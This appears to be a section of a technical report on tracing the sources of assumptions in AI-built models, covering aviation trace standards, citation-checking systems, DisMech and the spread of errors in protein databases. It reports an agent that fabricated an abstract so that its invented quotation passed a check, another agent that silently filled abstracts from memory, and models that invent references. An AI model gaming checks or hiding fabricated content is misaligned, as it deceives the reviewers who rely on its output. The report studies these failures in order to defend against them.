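Safety standards for cars, industrial equipment and aircraft all call for trace links. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US organization RTCA published in 2011. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. For levels A to C, developers must maintain a two-way chain of links from the requirements for the whole system to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements and finally to source code. They must also link requirements to test cases, and test cases to their results.

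Reviewers usually check only a sample of the links. They might follow a requirement down to the code and tests, or pick a piece of code and ask which requirement it serves. Developers also look for unlinked code systematically, by running tests written from the requirements and seeing which parts of the code are never exercised. Code may go unexercised because the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, the code is for a different configuration of the aircraft, or it serves no requirement at all.

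DO-178C calls code that traces to no requirement "extraneous code". Developers normally have to remove it and determine whether anything needs to be verified again. Such code is a concern because nobody has tested what it does against a stated intention.

The standard is more lenient towards requirements that trace to nothing above them. Designers often have to settle details that the system requirements leave open, such as how often a program reads a sensor. DO-178C calls these "derived requirements". Developers may keep them, but must explain why each one exists and pass it to the people assessing the safety of the whole system, who may know of a hazard that the software team does not.

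An auditor could treat the reactor's assumptions much the same way. M3 has no source and supports no requirement, so the auditor could ask the engineers to delete it or name a requirement that depends on it, such as a limit on how often the pump and valve fail together. M1 also has no source, but R1 depends on it, so like a derived requirement, it should go to the plant's safety team with a written explanation.

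However, an explanation supports M1 less well than it supports a derived requirement. A designer can decide that a program will read a sensor ten times a second, and programmers can make it do so. Writing down that an existing valve opens within 3 seconds does not make it true, so the engineers would have to measure the valve. Alternatively, they could turn M1 into a real requirement by ordering a valve that must open within 3 seconds and testing it on delivery.

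Developers do not always follow rules about trace links. Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined software documentation that medical device makers had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. They found significant gaps between the links that the guidelines prescribed and those in the submissions.

### Links that software can reason about

A cross in a matrix shows that two items have a connection but not what the connection means. Erata, Gardent and colleagues (2024), in *ModelWriter*, describe a platform that gives each type of link an exact meaning, so that software can draw conclusions from it. Their example comes from Airbus, which has written rules for installing equipment in its aircraft. The platform uses five types of link between these rules:

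| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A contains B | B is a part of A |
| A refines B | A adds detail to B |
| A equals B | A and B state the same properties |
| A requires B | A design can satisfy A only if it satisfies B |
| A conflicts with B | A design that satisfies either one cannot satisfy the other |

A component called Tarski lets users write laws for these links in a form of first-order logic. One of the laws is

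$$\text{requires}(a,b) \wedge \text{conflicts}(b,c) \Rightarrow \text{conflicts}(a,c).$$

If $a$ needs, refines or contains $b$, and $b$ rules out $c$, then $a$ rules out $c$.

The platform finds the first links by translating each written rule into logic and passing the results to a theorem prover. In a demonstration with six rules, one rule placed a bracket in a hydraulic area and another placed it in a fuel tank. The platform's background knowledge states that these areas are separate, so the prover found a conflict. Other rules also required the bracket to be in the hydraulic area, and Tarski used the laws to infer that they conflicted with the fuel-tank rule too, adding three conflicts to the one found from the text.

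The same method could reveal a problem with the reactor's quench proof. Suppose a site survey finds that the quench tank stands outdoors and its water reaches 30 °C in August, and someone records a conflict between the survey and M2, which sets the limit at 25 °C. Because the quench proof requires M2, the software would infer that the proof also conflicts with the survey, even if that person had never seen the proof. Engineers could also add a law that every assumption must have at least one source. The software would then report M1, M2 and M3 as violations.

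These inferences are reliable only if the links they start from are correct. Erata and colleagues tested the translation step on 960 Airbus rules. The software parsed 97.5% of them, and the researchers judged about 96% of the formulas from complete parses likely to be correct. A wrong formula could produce a false link, and the laws could then produce more false links from it. Tarski therefore displays inferred links as dashed lines, and users can decide which to accept.

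### Recovering links after the fact

Many existing models have few trace links or none. A language model can try to recover the missing links by comparing the finished model with a collection of documents and proposing matches. Two common measures of success are precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall, the share of true links that the system proposed. If a model has ten true links and a system proposes twelve links, nine of them correct, the system's precision is 75% and its recall is 90%.

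We found no measurements of this kind for formal world models. The closest results we found are for older language models on related tasks. *Working Document* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025), a review of 94 papers on formalizing requirements, describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 checked whether detailed requirements covered all the general ones, a task similar to looking for an empty column in a traceability matrix. When the researchers removed a detailed requirement, GPT-3.5 detected the gap with 99.7% recall.

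A system that always reported a gap would achieve 100% recall, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever nothing was missing. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 correctly recognized full coverage in four of the five datasets when nothing was missing. This is reassuring, but five cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

Language models did worse at finding conflicts. In another experiment that Beg and colleagues describe, ChatGPT alone had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.31, so most of the conflicts it reported were real, but it missed more than two thirds of the real conflicts. SAT-LLM, which combines a language model with a logic solver, had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.83. This supports ModelWriter's use of separate components to interpret the text and to reason about the result. Current language models are far more capable, so these scores are weak evidence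 of how well they would do.

Even a system that made no matching errors could mistake a document that agrees with M1 for the source of M1, and better language models cannot fix this. Suppose the system searches the plant's files, finds a datasheet for a valve that opens within 3 seconds, and proposes the datasheet as the source. But the AI that wrote M1 never opened the datasheet, so M1 did not come from it.

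The document may still be valuable, because an engineer can now check whether it describes the valve in the plant. But recording it as an ordinary source would remove M1 from the list of assumptions without a source, and an assessor might never look at it again. The search can also favour documents that agree with the model. A system looking for a match to "3 seconds" might pass over a datasheet that gives 5 seconds, even though that datasheet would be more important to find.

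Software should therefore label a recovered link as inferred, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends. Gotel and Finkelstein also saw a place for information supplied later, since the people responsible can use hindsight and answer the question at hand. But they thought the details would become increasingly hard to reconstruct without notes written at the time. For example, a datasheet found later cannot show whether the AI meant 3 seconds as a typical opening time or an upper limit.

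### ASKEM and Terarium

In December 2021 the US defence research agency, DARPA, announced Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM), a programme to build traceability into scientific modelling from the start (DARPA, 2021). The agency said existing modelling pipelines did not keep track of the inputs, assumptions and choices that went into a model. It wanted AI tools that would help experts maintain and reuse models "with traceability across knowledge sources, model assumptions, and model fitness". It planned to demonstrate the tools on epidemics and space weather, and announced the research teams the following September (DARPA, 2022).

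The Canadian company Uncharted Software developed Terarium, the programme's main user interface. Shephard Media's *DARPA picks Canadian firm for AI-based modelling research project* put the company's contract at $19.3 million and the expected completion date at January 2026.

A Terarium user could upload a scientific paper and have the software extract a model and its parameter values. The user then built a diagram connecting papers, datasets and models to operations such as calibration and simulation. According to Uncharted (2024), the diagram served as a reproducible record of every step from extraction to simulation. DARPA's *Integrated HMI System*, the programme's guide to Terarium, also describes AI-generated "model cards" that list a model's strengths and limitations, and a solver that checks its outputs for unphysical predictions.

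For the reactor, this kind of diagram could show that the heat-release law came from a particular paper. M1 would be harder to trace, because Terarium's AI assistant could write code to configure a model and so could introduce a number that was in none of the uploaded documents. The guide describes connections among papers, datasets and models but does not mention a separate source for each assumption.

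*Terarium Highlighted in Science* (Crouch, 2025), a post on Uncharted's website, describes a more detailed record. It quotes the journal *Science* as reporting that Terarium documents every decision, including scientific assumptions. If it does, an assessor could find the step at which M1 entered the model, but not necessarily any evidence for M1.

Uncharted also evaluated Terarium on epidemiological modelling. *Integrating Human Expertise and AI Capabilities*, the company's summary of that work, lists poor traceability of assumptions as one of the field's lasting problems. The summary gives no results, and we found no measurements elsewhere of whether Terarium helped people trace assumptions, so we don't know whether ASKEM achieved this part of its aim.

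The public version of the software is no longer being developed. DARPA's *Terarium* repository has been read-only since 7 April 2025, about nine months before Uncharted's contract was due to end. Others can still copy and extend the code under its open-source licence. Uncharted was still promoting Terarium in December 2025 and may have continued to develop it privately.

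## Checking that a cited source exists and supports the assumption

In the reactor's traceability matrix, M1, M2 and M3 have no source. If an engineer asked a language model to fill the gaps, it might cite a relevant paper, an irrelevant one, or one that does not exist. L1 has a source, but an assessor still needs to know whether that paper supports the law. Checking a citation means answering four questions.

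| Question | What a "yes" means for L1 | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference resolve? | The identifier leads to a paper with the title given | A program |
| Is the quoted text in the source? | The sentence stating the law appears in the paper, word for word | A program with a reliable copy of the paper |
| Does the text assert the assumption? | The sentence is about this reaction at these temperatures | A person, or a language model that makes some errors |
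| Is the finding the source's own? | The researchers measured the heat themselves and did not take the law from an earlier paper | Usually a person, sometimes a program |

A deterministic program follows fixed rules and gives the same result for the same input, so how confident an AI sounds doesn't affect the result. It can check whether a reference resolves and whether a quotation appears in the source. Fixed rules are poor at judging whether a text asserts an assumption, because that depends on what the text means.

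### References that do not exist

Language models still make up many references when they work from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it. In 55.4% of the responses, they could not find the title in any of four bibliographic indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models and was 35.3% overall for the five models released in 2026.

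The task resembles finding a source for M1. In 50 of the 69 passages, the original reference was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no suitable paper to find. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1% of the time, while most of the other models never declined. This partly explains why Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated.

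A program has to check that a reference's title and identifier belong to the same paper, not just that both exist. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Even when a reference led to a real paper, its author list was correct only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the model had usually got the first author right and invented the rest.

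These models could not search the web, so the test was harder than much everyday use. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined ten systems that could search the web. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses these systems cited had probably never existed, because they did not load and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may be lower.

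Automatic link checking removed most of these errors. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program for testing links, and the share of cited addresses that did not load fell below 1% for each. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The program could not classify another 10–20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and websites that block automated visitors. The program helped only models that acted on its results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, ran the program but kept proposing addresses that had already been flagged.

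Programs that check citations also make mistakes. An audit of 50 survey papers about language models first reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be traced to a source. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a corrected version of that audit, explains that extracting text from PDFs can break an identifier, making it look invented. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that a rule-based checker agreed with hand-made labels on only 46.0% of 50 citations. Adding a language model as a judge raised agreement to 96.0%, but always answering "real" would have scored 88%, the share of those citations that were real. On a harder set, the checker and judge together caught 78% of the fabricated citations.

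A provenance record can avoid much of this trouble by storing the title along with an identifier that software can look up, so the program doesn't have to interpret a free-text reference.

### Exact quotation in DisMech

DisMech, the Disorder Mechanisms Knowledge Base, applies such checks on a large scale. It describes how diseases develop, using graphs whose nodes are biological states or processes and whose edges are causal links between them. AI agents do most of the drafting, so DisMech, like an AI-assembled formal world model, contains many AI-written claims that need sources. It is not itself a formal world model, because nobody proves theorems about it.

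*Agentic Biomedical Curation*, a draft paper about the project, describes three layers of validation, none of which uses a language model. The program runs them in order and stops at the first failure.

- **Structure.** Each entry must have the required fields, and each field must contain a permitted kind of value. In the project's experience, this layer catches the most errors.
- **Terms.** Every standard medical term must exist in the official vocabulary, and its name must match its identifier. HP:0001324 means muscle weakness, for example, so the program rejects an entry that labels it "Hypotonia", which is low muscle tone.
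- **Quotations.** Each quotation must appear word for word in DisMech's stored copy of the cited source.

The same layers of checks could apply to a reactor model. The structure check would require every assumption to have a unit and a source, the term check would compare "coolant valve" with the plant's equipment list, and the quotation check would search the cited paper for the sentence that supports L1.

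The quotation check rejects paraphrases, even accurate ones, so that it can be done by matching strings, without judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It catches invented quotations and real ones that an agent has attached to the wrong paper. But it allows an ellipsis to join separate passages, so a quotation could still leave out an important qualification.

In a later count, recorded in DisMech's register of design decisions, 133,610 of 138,867 quotations (96.2%) passed. The rest may not be fabricated, because differences in spacing or character encoding can also make a quotation fail. Equations would probably fail more often than prose, since software often garbles them when it extracts text from a PDF. For L1, it might work better to quote the sentence that introduces the law and have a person compare the equation with the source.

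The check also applies only where someone has supplied a quotation. In July 2026, an internal review by DisMech counted 17,912 causal edges and 79,862 items of evidence. It found that 94.7% of disease-process nodes had evidence of their own, but only 47.1% of edges did. This gap is serious because the edges represent the causal claims. Similarly, one paper might show that the reactor's chemicals give off heat, and another that the vessel warms up, without either supporting the rate in L1.

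### An agent that fabricated the stored text

A quotation check is only as reliable as the copy of the source it searches. The draft paper describes an incident in which someone asked an agent to add a claim about a symptom, with a reference. The agent produced a plausible quotation, and the check failed because the stored text did not contain it. The agent had instructions to resolve the failure, so it made up an abstract that included the quotation and saved that as the stored text.

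The entry then passed all three layers. According to the draft, a reviewer who glanced at the results would have accepted it. This is error laundering, because the successful check made an invented claim look better supported than before.

DisMech responded with a written rule that only the project's fetching tool may create stored text and that nobody may write or edit it by hand. It also added an automatic check for files with the wrong structure and for signs of known fabrications. According to the draft, neither measure proves that a stored text matches the original. The draft proposes fetching sources again to compare them with the stored copies, and blocking agents from writing to the store wherever the software allows.

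An earlier draft had called the store "non-fabricatable", but the internal reviewer found no technical barrier that justified the word. The reviewer also noted that the incident was reported without the total number of cases it came from, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

The person or program that proposes an assumption should not be able to change the evidence used to check it. If the AI that wrote M1 could also add files to the plant's folder of datasheets, a matching quotation from that folder would be worthless unless someone compared the file with the manufacturer's copy. EG-VAR, the system for questions about tables, avoids this problem by letting only the software that runs its tools enter values into a proof.

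### Whether the quotation supports the claim

A real quotation from a real paper may still not support the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The link works and the page is about Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, which contradicts the claim.

DisMech records part of this judgment in two fields. The `supports` field records whether the source supports the claim, refutes it or has no bearing on it. The `directness` field records whether the quotation is about the same thing as the claim or about something close to it. DisMech's *The Evidence Model* explains that a mouse experiment cited for a human disease is indirect because the reader has to infer that people respond as mice do. A study of five patients can be direct even though it is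 weak evidence.

The same distinction applies to L1. Measurements of the plant's exact reaction would be direct evidence even from only two runs, while a hundred runs with a different catalyst would be indirect evidence. DisMech deliberately has no field for the strength of evidence, because judging strength takes information about the study that the record does not contain. A curator can judge directness from the quotation and the claim alone, which are both in the record.

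DisMech's `supports` field once had a "partial" option, which curators used for at least four different things, including indirect support and irrelevance. In August 2026, DisMech removed the option and changed all 11,620 items that had used it to "support". It left `directness` blank for these items, which is accurate because nobody had assessed it. But curators had judged some of the items irrelevant, and those will count as support until someone reviews them.

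Unsupportive citations seem to be more common than invented ones when language models can search. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a test of seven models by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which 50–90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) found that about 42% of cited claims lacked support even in the best setting. Neither the 30% nor the 42% figure is a good estimate for the strongest current systems, because GPT-4o is now old and the 42% figure comes from a very small model that can run on a personal device.

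The same summary also offers some evidence about the cause. It describes a 2026 study in which van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A neat citation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the source. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links and relevant topics can give readers a false sense of trust for much the same reason.

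Checking support by hand is slow, so many systems ask another language model whether the claim follows from what the source states. *GANDR* (2026), a system for answering legal questions, compared its automatic check with the judgments of two annotators with legal training. The check flagged 87.5% of the claims that the annotators thought needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were correct. When it had to choose among four verdicts, such as "partial" or "miscited", it agreed with the annotators only 45.8% of the time.

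Those figures overstate how far an assessor can rely on a pass. The researchers chose equal numbers of claims from each of the check's four verdicts, so the check had passed only about a quarter of the sample. The published figures imply that it passed 35 of the 131 claims on which the annotators agreed, and that the annotators questioned 11 of those 35, or nearly a third. The sample is small, but the result suggests using such a check to find bad citations rather than to certify good ones.

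Agreement among language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* scored eight models against labels produced by a panel of six models. If all the models misread technical prose in the same way, the scores would not show it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) addresses the reliability of the measurement itself and sets a statistical bound on the share of unsupported citations that the verifier misses. An assessor could use such a bound to decide how far to trust L1's citation, if the bound held for chemical engineering papers.

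Narrower questions may be easier to check. In a 2026 study that the summary also describes, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer eight set questions about papers relevant to a weather model. Its answers matched human-checked answers 86–98% of the time. For L1, the questions could include which temperatures the measurements covered and which catalyst the researchers used, and software could compare the answers with the plant's temperatures and catalyst. That would have shown that the AI rounded the top of the law's range up to 95 °C when the measurements stopped at 93 °C.

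### Whose finding it is

Papers often state facts that they did not establish. For example, the introduction to a paper on stirrer design may give a heat-release law and cite earlier work for it. A quotation from that introduction could pass every check so far, even though the stirrer paper contains no measurements that support the law.

DisMech's `quote_role` field records whether a quotation is the paper's own result, background that it repeats from elsewhere, or a review's synthesis of other people's work. DisMech added the field because of a study of chick embryos whose introduction described how a disease affects human babies. Recording the evidence as an animal study would have implied that the chicks provided evidence about infant deaths. Recording it as a human study was accurate about the fact but implied that the researchers had studied people. With the field, a curator can record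 the quotation as human evidence that the paper repeats as background.

A program can sometimes fill in this field. Many medical abstracts have labelled sections, and a quotation from the section headed "Background" is probably background. But researchers often end that section by describing their own work, so DisMech uses the labels only to suggest items for a curator to read. Most abstracts have no such labels, and the field is still blank for almost the whole knowledge base. When the field says "background", the checker should repeat the check on the earlier paper.

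### Setting the rules instead of reviewing every output

The draft paper *Agentic Biomedical Curation* uses DisMech to argue that people should write rules for software to apply to everything, instead of approving what AI agents draft, which is the usual arrangement. The paper argues that agents now produce more than people can check against the sources, so approval becomes a formality. The rules would include the required fields, the permitted terms and the exact-quotation check. The paper calls this approach "human-regulating-the-loop".

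Automated checks work well where a rule can settle the matter. A person skimming a hundred references will miss a made-up identifier that a program would catch every time, however persuasive the agent that supplied it. Improving a rule also helps every later entry. When DisMech's curators noticed agents treating reports on sick animals as human evidence, they tightened the definitions and added a warning for all subsequent work.

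Such rules cannot check relevance. An agent can quote a real sentence from a real paper that has nothing to do with the claim, and all three layers will accept it. The internal review describes a related error in which the paper, the quotation and the medical term were all genuine but the agent had researched the wrong disease. The draft acknowledges this limitation and relies on people and a language model to review relevance. It reports that these reviews "have occasionally failed", and the language model's findings are only advisory.

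Requiring an exact quotation for every assumption could even make the problem worse. In the reactor model, an AI with no source for M1 might attach the closest sentence it could find about valves, and M1 would no longer stand out in the matrix. An agent that will invent an abstract to pass a check would presumably also use an irrelevant quotation. A sensible rule would therefore have to accept "no source" as a valid entry, so that an agent has no reason to hide the gap.

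DisMech still uses human review. Its decision register describes the review of each proposed change as the point where people are involved, although some routine changes can merge automatically once they pass the checks. According to the register, contributors should not assume that a person has verified every line an agent wrote.

Nobody has yet shown how well this arrangement works. The draft paper proposes two evaluations, but we found no results from either. In one, researchers would insert known errors into valid entries, including irrelevant quotations and fabricated stored text, and measure which checks catch them. In the other, experts would audit a sample of claims that DisMech had already accepted. The internal review said that without such results the approach "remains a persuasive design proposal", and that the largest remaining gap was whether quotations support their claims.

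The project has since started to address relevance. Its register, which runs to October 2026, describes a weekly audit in which a language model compares each claim with its quotation and labels the pair a match, a mismatch or a partial match. Curators use the labels to decide what to recheck, and the labels never change an entry automatically. We found no figures on their accuracy. According to DisMech's public disclaimer, its validation guarantees real citations, exact quotations and real terms but "does not guarantee scientific correctness". The project describes itself as pre-alpha and expects errors.

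### True statements that carry no information

A statement can be true, even proven, without telling the reader anything useful. *Beyond Correctness* (Jiang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in documentation for formal libraries, which are collections of functions and machine-checked theorems about them. Language models now write some of this documentation, and developers usually check only whether it is correct.

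One of their examples is a function that encodes a list of characters in a format called Base64. A language model proposed two statements about it, and the theorem prover ACL2 proved both:

- The result is a list of characters.
- Encoding an empty list gives an empty list.

The first statement only repeats the function's interface, the published description of what the function accepts and returns. It would be true of any function with that interface, including one that ignores its input and always returns a list containing a single character. The second statement would be false of that function, so it gives some information about how the encoder behaves.

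Jiang and colleagues call a statement attributable if it depends on the function's specific behaviour in this way. Let $f$ be the function, and let $C(I)$ be the set of all functions that satisfy its interface $I$. A statement $\varphi$ that is true of $f$ is attributable if

$$\text{there is some } g \in C(I) \text{ for which } \varphi \text{ is false.}$$

The DocAuth system uses two steps to test whether a statement about a function is attributable. It first replaces the function with a placeholder that lets ACL2 assume only the function's interface, then tries to prove the statement again. If the proof succeeds, the statement holds for every function with that interface and is not attributable. Otherwise, DocAuth builds up to 16 simple alternative functions and looks for one that makes the statement false. If it finds one, readers can check the counterexample themselves. If it finds none,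 the question stays open because a wider search might succeed.

The researchers asked three language models for statements about 150 functions. For about a third of the functions, each model produced at least one statement that ACL2 could prove but that was not attributable. From the weakest model to the strongest, the share of false statements fell from 39.7% to 2.0%, but the share of true, non-attributable statements fell only from 8.5% to 5.3%.

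DocAuth then turns the attributable statements into English sentences, translates each sentence back into logic and repeats the test, because the rewording might have lost the informative part. A second language model judged 94.7% of the published sentences attributable, compared with 82.9% for a similar process that checked only for truth. Using a language model to filter the sentences from the truth-only process raised the 82.9% figure by 1.6 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

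Citations can be uninformative in the same way. Suppose an AI cites a sentence from the manufacturer's datasheet to support M1: "The valve opens automatically if power fails." The datasheet exists, the quotation is exact, the sentence is about the right valve, and the manufacturer established the fact. But the sentence would also be true of a valve that took 30 seconds to open, so it doesn't support the figure of 3 seconds. A careful reader would notice that it gives no opening time, but a reader or language model that checked only whether the source was relevant and consistent with M1 would probably accept it.

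DocAuth's method suggests a simple test for such cases: changing the assumption and checking whether the quotation still fits. If "3 seconds" and "30 seconds" fit equally well, the quotation supports neither. For L1, the checker could double the rate at which the reaction gives off heat. A sentence calling the reaction "strongly exothermic" would still fit, but a table of measured rates would not. The test is less rigorous for citations than for functions, because ACL2 can prove that a counterexample satisfies an interface, whereas someone still has to judge whether an English sentence rules out 30 seconds.

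Informative statements also help reveal later changes. Jiang and colleagues made small edits that changed what their functions did but not their interfaces. Of the attributable statements they could test, 64.8% became false after at least one edit, which would alert a developer that the documentation was out of date. By definition, none of the non-attributable statements became false. If someone changed M1 to 30 seconds, a datasheet that gave the opening time would conflict with the new number, but the sentence about power failure would still appear to support it.

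## How the true origin of an assumption is lost

When an AI writes M1, the line "AI generation, no source" accurately records its origin. Keeping that record accurate is harder, because four ordinary events can make M1 look better founded than it is, even if nobody is dishonest.

| Event | M1's apparent origin afterwards |
|---|---|
| An engineer approves M1, and the software replaces the author's name | Human author |
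| Another team copies the number into its own model without the label | Unknown, or whatever that team assumes |
| The team publishes its model, and others cite the paper | Cited literature |
| Someone simulates valve data from M1 and stores the file with plant measurements | Empirical dataset |

In none of these cases has anyone timed the valve.

### Approval

Suppose an engineer accepts M1 without testing it. If the software has only one author field, which names whoever last accepted the entry, it will record M1 as a human assumption, just like H1, which the engineer did choose. Penkov and Shen's laboratory notebook loses information in a similar way when it relabels an edited value as manual.

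We found no measurements of how often this happens to AI-written assumptions. The closest evidence comes from UniProt, a large protein database with a manually curated part, Swiss-Prot, and an automatically annotated part, TrEMBL. An annotation is a description attached to an entry, such as what a protein does. Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, report that curators increasingly start from existing annotations, even when they work by hand. *On patterns and re-use in bioinformatics databases* found that about 91% of the sentences in Swiss-Prot occur more than once. Reuse is often reasonable, because similar proteins tend to do similar things. But "manually curated" only means that a curator accepted a sentence, and that curator may not have written it or known where it first came from.

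A person may also approve something without seeing that an AI made it up. *Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise from an April 2026 workshop on AI agents for curators of the Gene Ontology, a project that catalogues what genes do. An agent had to add the abstracts of listed papers to a table, but its connection to PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, sometimes failed. The agent then switched to another service, which returned truncated text, and completed the abstracts from its training data without telling anyone. As a result, the table had real paper identifiers next to partly invented text.

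Many participants noticed that the abstracts were wrong, but the organizers learned why only by reading the agent's logs afterwards. The organizers had left out their usual automatic checks to keep the workshop simple. The case resembles DisMech's fabricated abstract, except that here the agent had no failed check to get around. A curator who approved such a row would have put a human name on made-up text with a real citation.

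### Copying

A team that copies M1 into a model of a second reactor can easily leave the origin label behind, because the model needs M1's number and unit to run but not its label.

Biologists have dealt with this problem for decades. Reading a protein's sequence is much quicker than determining its function in a laboratory, so a protein's database annotation is usually copied from a similar sequence. If the original annotation is wrong, the error is copied too, and a later project may copy it again. Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, call the results "chains of misannotation". In 2002 they developed a probabilistic model of how such errors spread and applied it to a simple database. The 2005 paper applies the model to databases with several levels.

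A much simpler calculation, which is not theirs, shows how copying can do so much damage. Suppose a share $s$ of new entries come from experiments and are correct. Every other new entry copies a randomly chosen existing one, and each act of copying introduces a fresh error with probability $c$. If a share $E$ of the existing entries are wrong, a new entry is wrong with probability

$$(1-s)\,[\,1-(1-E)(1-c)\,].$$

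The database keeps getting worse until this probability equals $E$, which happens at

$$E^{*}=\frac{(1-s)\,c}{s+c-sc}.$$

If 5% of entries come from experiments and copying has a 5% error rate, $E^{*}$ is about 49%. If only 1% come from experiments, it is about 83%. A database would approach these levels slowly, and people correct some errors along the way, so the figures are not forecasts. But they show that careful copying is not enough if nobody adds new measurements.

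In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) measured how often four databases assigned proteins the wrong function. They chose 37 families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) whose functions were already known from experiments. They took 7,255 sequences that the databases had assigned to these families and put each through up to four tests. A sequence had to match the patterns of its broad superfamily and its specific family, contain the parts known to be essential for the reaction, and score well enough against a statistical model of the family. They counted a sequence as misannotated if it failed any test.

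The table gives the average error rates for three of the six superfamilies in the three databases that relied mainly on automatic annotation.

| Database | Enolase | Crotonase | Terpene cyclase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBank NR | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| TrEMBL | 22% | 32% | 8% |
| KEGG | 22% | 46% | 3% |

In the worst superfamily, the average error rate was above 60%. Swiss-Prot's rates were at or near zero for four of the six superfamilies. The tests seem to have been accurate, since they had correctly classified 26 of the 27 additional sequences that laboratories later characterized. Schnoes and colleagues warn against applying the rates to whole databases because they chose superfamilies in which similar enzymes do different jobs.

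Almost none of the relevant sequences submitted to NR in 1993 had wrong annotations, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Copying probably explains part of the increase. One sequence with the wrong enzyme name had 11 close relatives with the same wrong name, and clusters of errors often appeared around a single early mistake. But Schnoes and colleagues could not establish how each annotation had arisen, because NR's records did not include this.

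About 85% of the errors in NR were annotations more specific than the evidence supported. Some annotations also lost their qualifiers as they were passed on. The phrase "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" began as the name of a pattern that many enzymes share. Without its source, it reads as the name of one enzyme that performs both reactions, and no such enzyme exists in that superfamily. M1 could have lost a qualifier in the same way if the AI had written "valve opening time, rough estimate: 3 seconds" and the next team had copied only "3 seconds".

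When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the wrong annotations in NR, 96% had not changed. NR archives researchers' submissions, so its staff usually could not correct the annotations themselves.

### What changed in the gene databases

Schnoes and colleagues recommended evidence codes, short labels for the kind of evidence behind each annotation. Several databases already used them, and since 2006 GenBank has had a structured field for the source of an annotation. In *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank to see how well these measures had worked. About 73% of the records contained structured provenance information, and the other 27%, about 34 million, had none. Of the records with provenance, 10% relied on source records that had since been removed or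 merged with others, and nobody had updated the annotations.

A spelling mistake shows how hard it is to remove a copied error. Someone typed "Putaitve" instead of "Putative", and an earlier study found the misspelling in 99 related protein records. Curators had corrected many of the early ones, but Goudey and colleagues still found it in 83 records in GenBank and 46 in a related database, RefSeq. They also note that annotation software often calculates a confidence score for each result and then discards it. Later users therefore can't tell from the record whether a result is a guess or nearly certain.

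New findings can also take years to get into the databases. *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes* examined 32 papers from late 2016 that reported what particular proteins do. By January 2024, no curated Swiss-Prot entry cited any of them, although in 16 cases curated databases covered the proteins or close relatives.

Some newer policies make errors easier to trace. *Testing the Capability of Embedding-Based Alignments on the GST Superfamily Classification* describes how TrEMBL now routinely assigns protein names by numbered rules. If a rule is wrong, curators can look for every entry that depends on it. The database behind the *CyanoCyc cyanobacterial web portal* copies an annotation only if a person has curated the original and the two genes match closely. It also keeps every value it replaces in a history visible to users.

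UniProt is also removing sequences, to concentrate on high-quality, non-redundant sets of proteins. This could leave anyone who relied on a deleted entry unable to trace it, but *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* explains that a separate archive, UniParc, preserves the sequences and links to their source records. A library of formal world models would need a similar archive so that, if the first reactor team deletes M1, teams that copied it can still find out that an AI wrote it.

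These policies have not eliminated wrong annotations. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, researchers tested 122 sequences from one class of enzymes in the laboratory and inferred that at least 78% of the class might be misannotated.

### Publication

Suppose the second team publishes its model, and the methods section states that "the coolant valve opens within 3 s". A third team looking for a typical opening time finds the paper and cites it. The reference leads to a real paper, the quotation is exact, and the quoted sentence states the assumption. Only a reader who looked for a measurement of the opening time would discover that there isn't one.

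In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to test how far a made-up claim could spread. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review). By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Scientists then cited the preprints, even though at least one stated that the whole paper was made up. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* treated the preprints as legitimate sources, and that the journal later retracted it. People invented this claim, not an AI, and the chatbots are now old, but M1 could spread the same way with far fewer warning signs.

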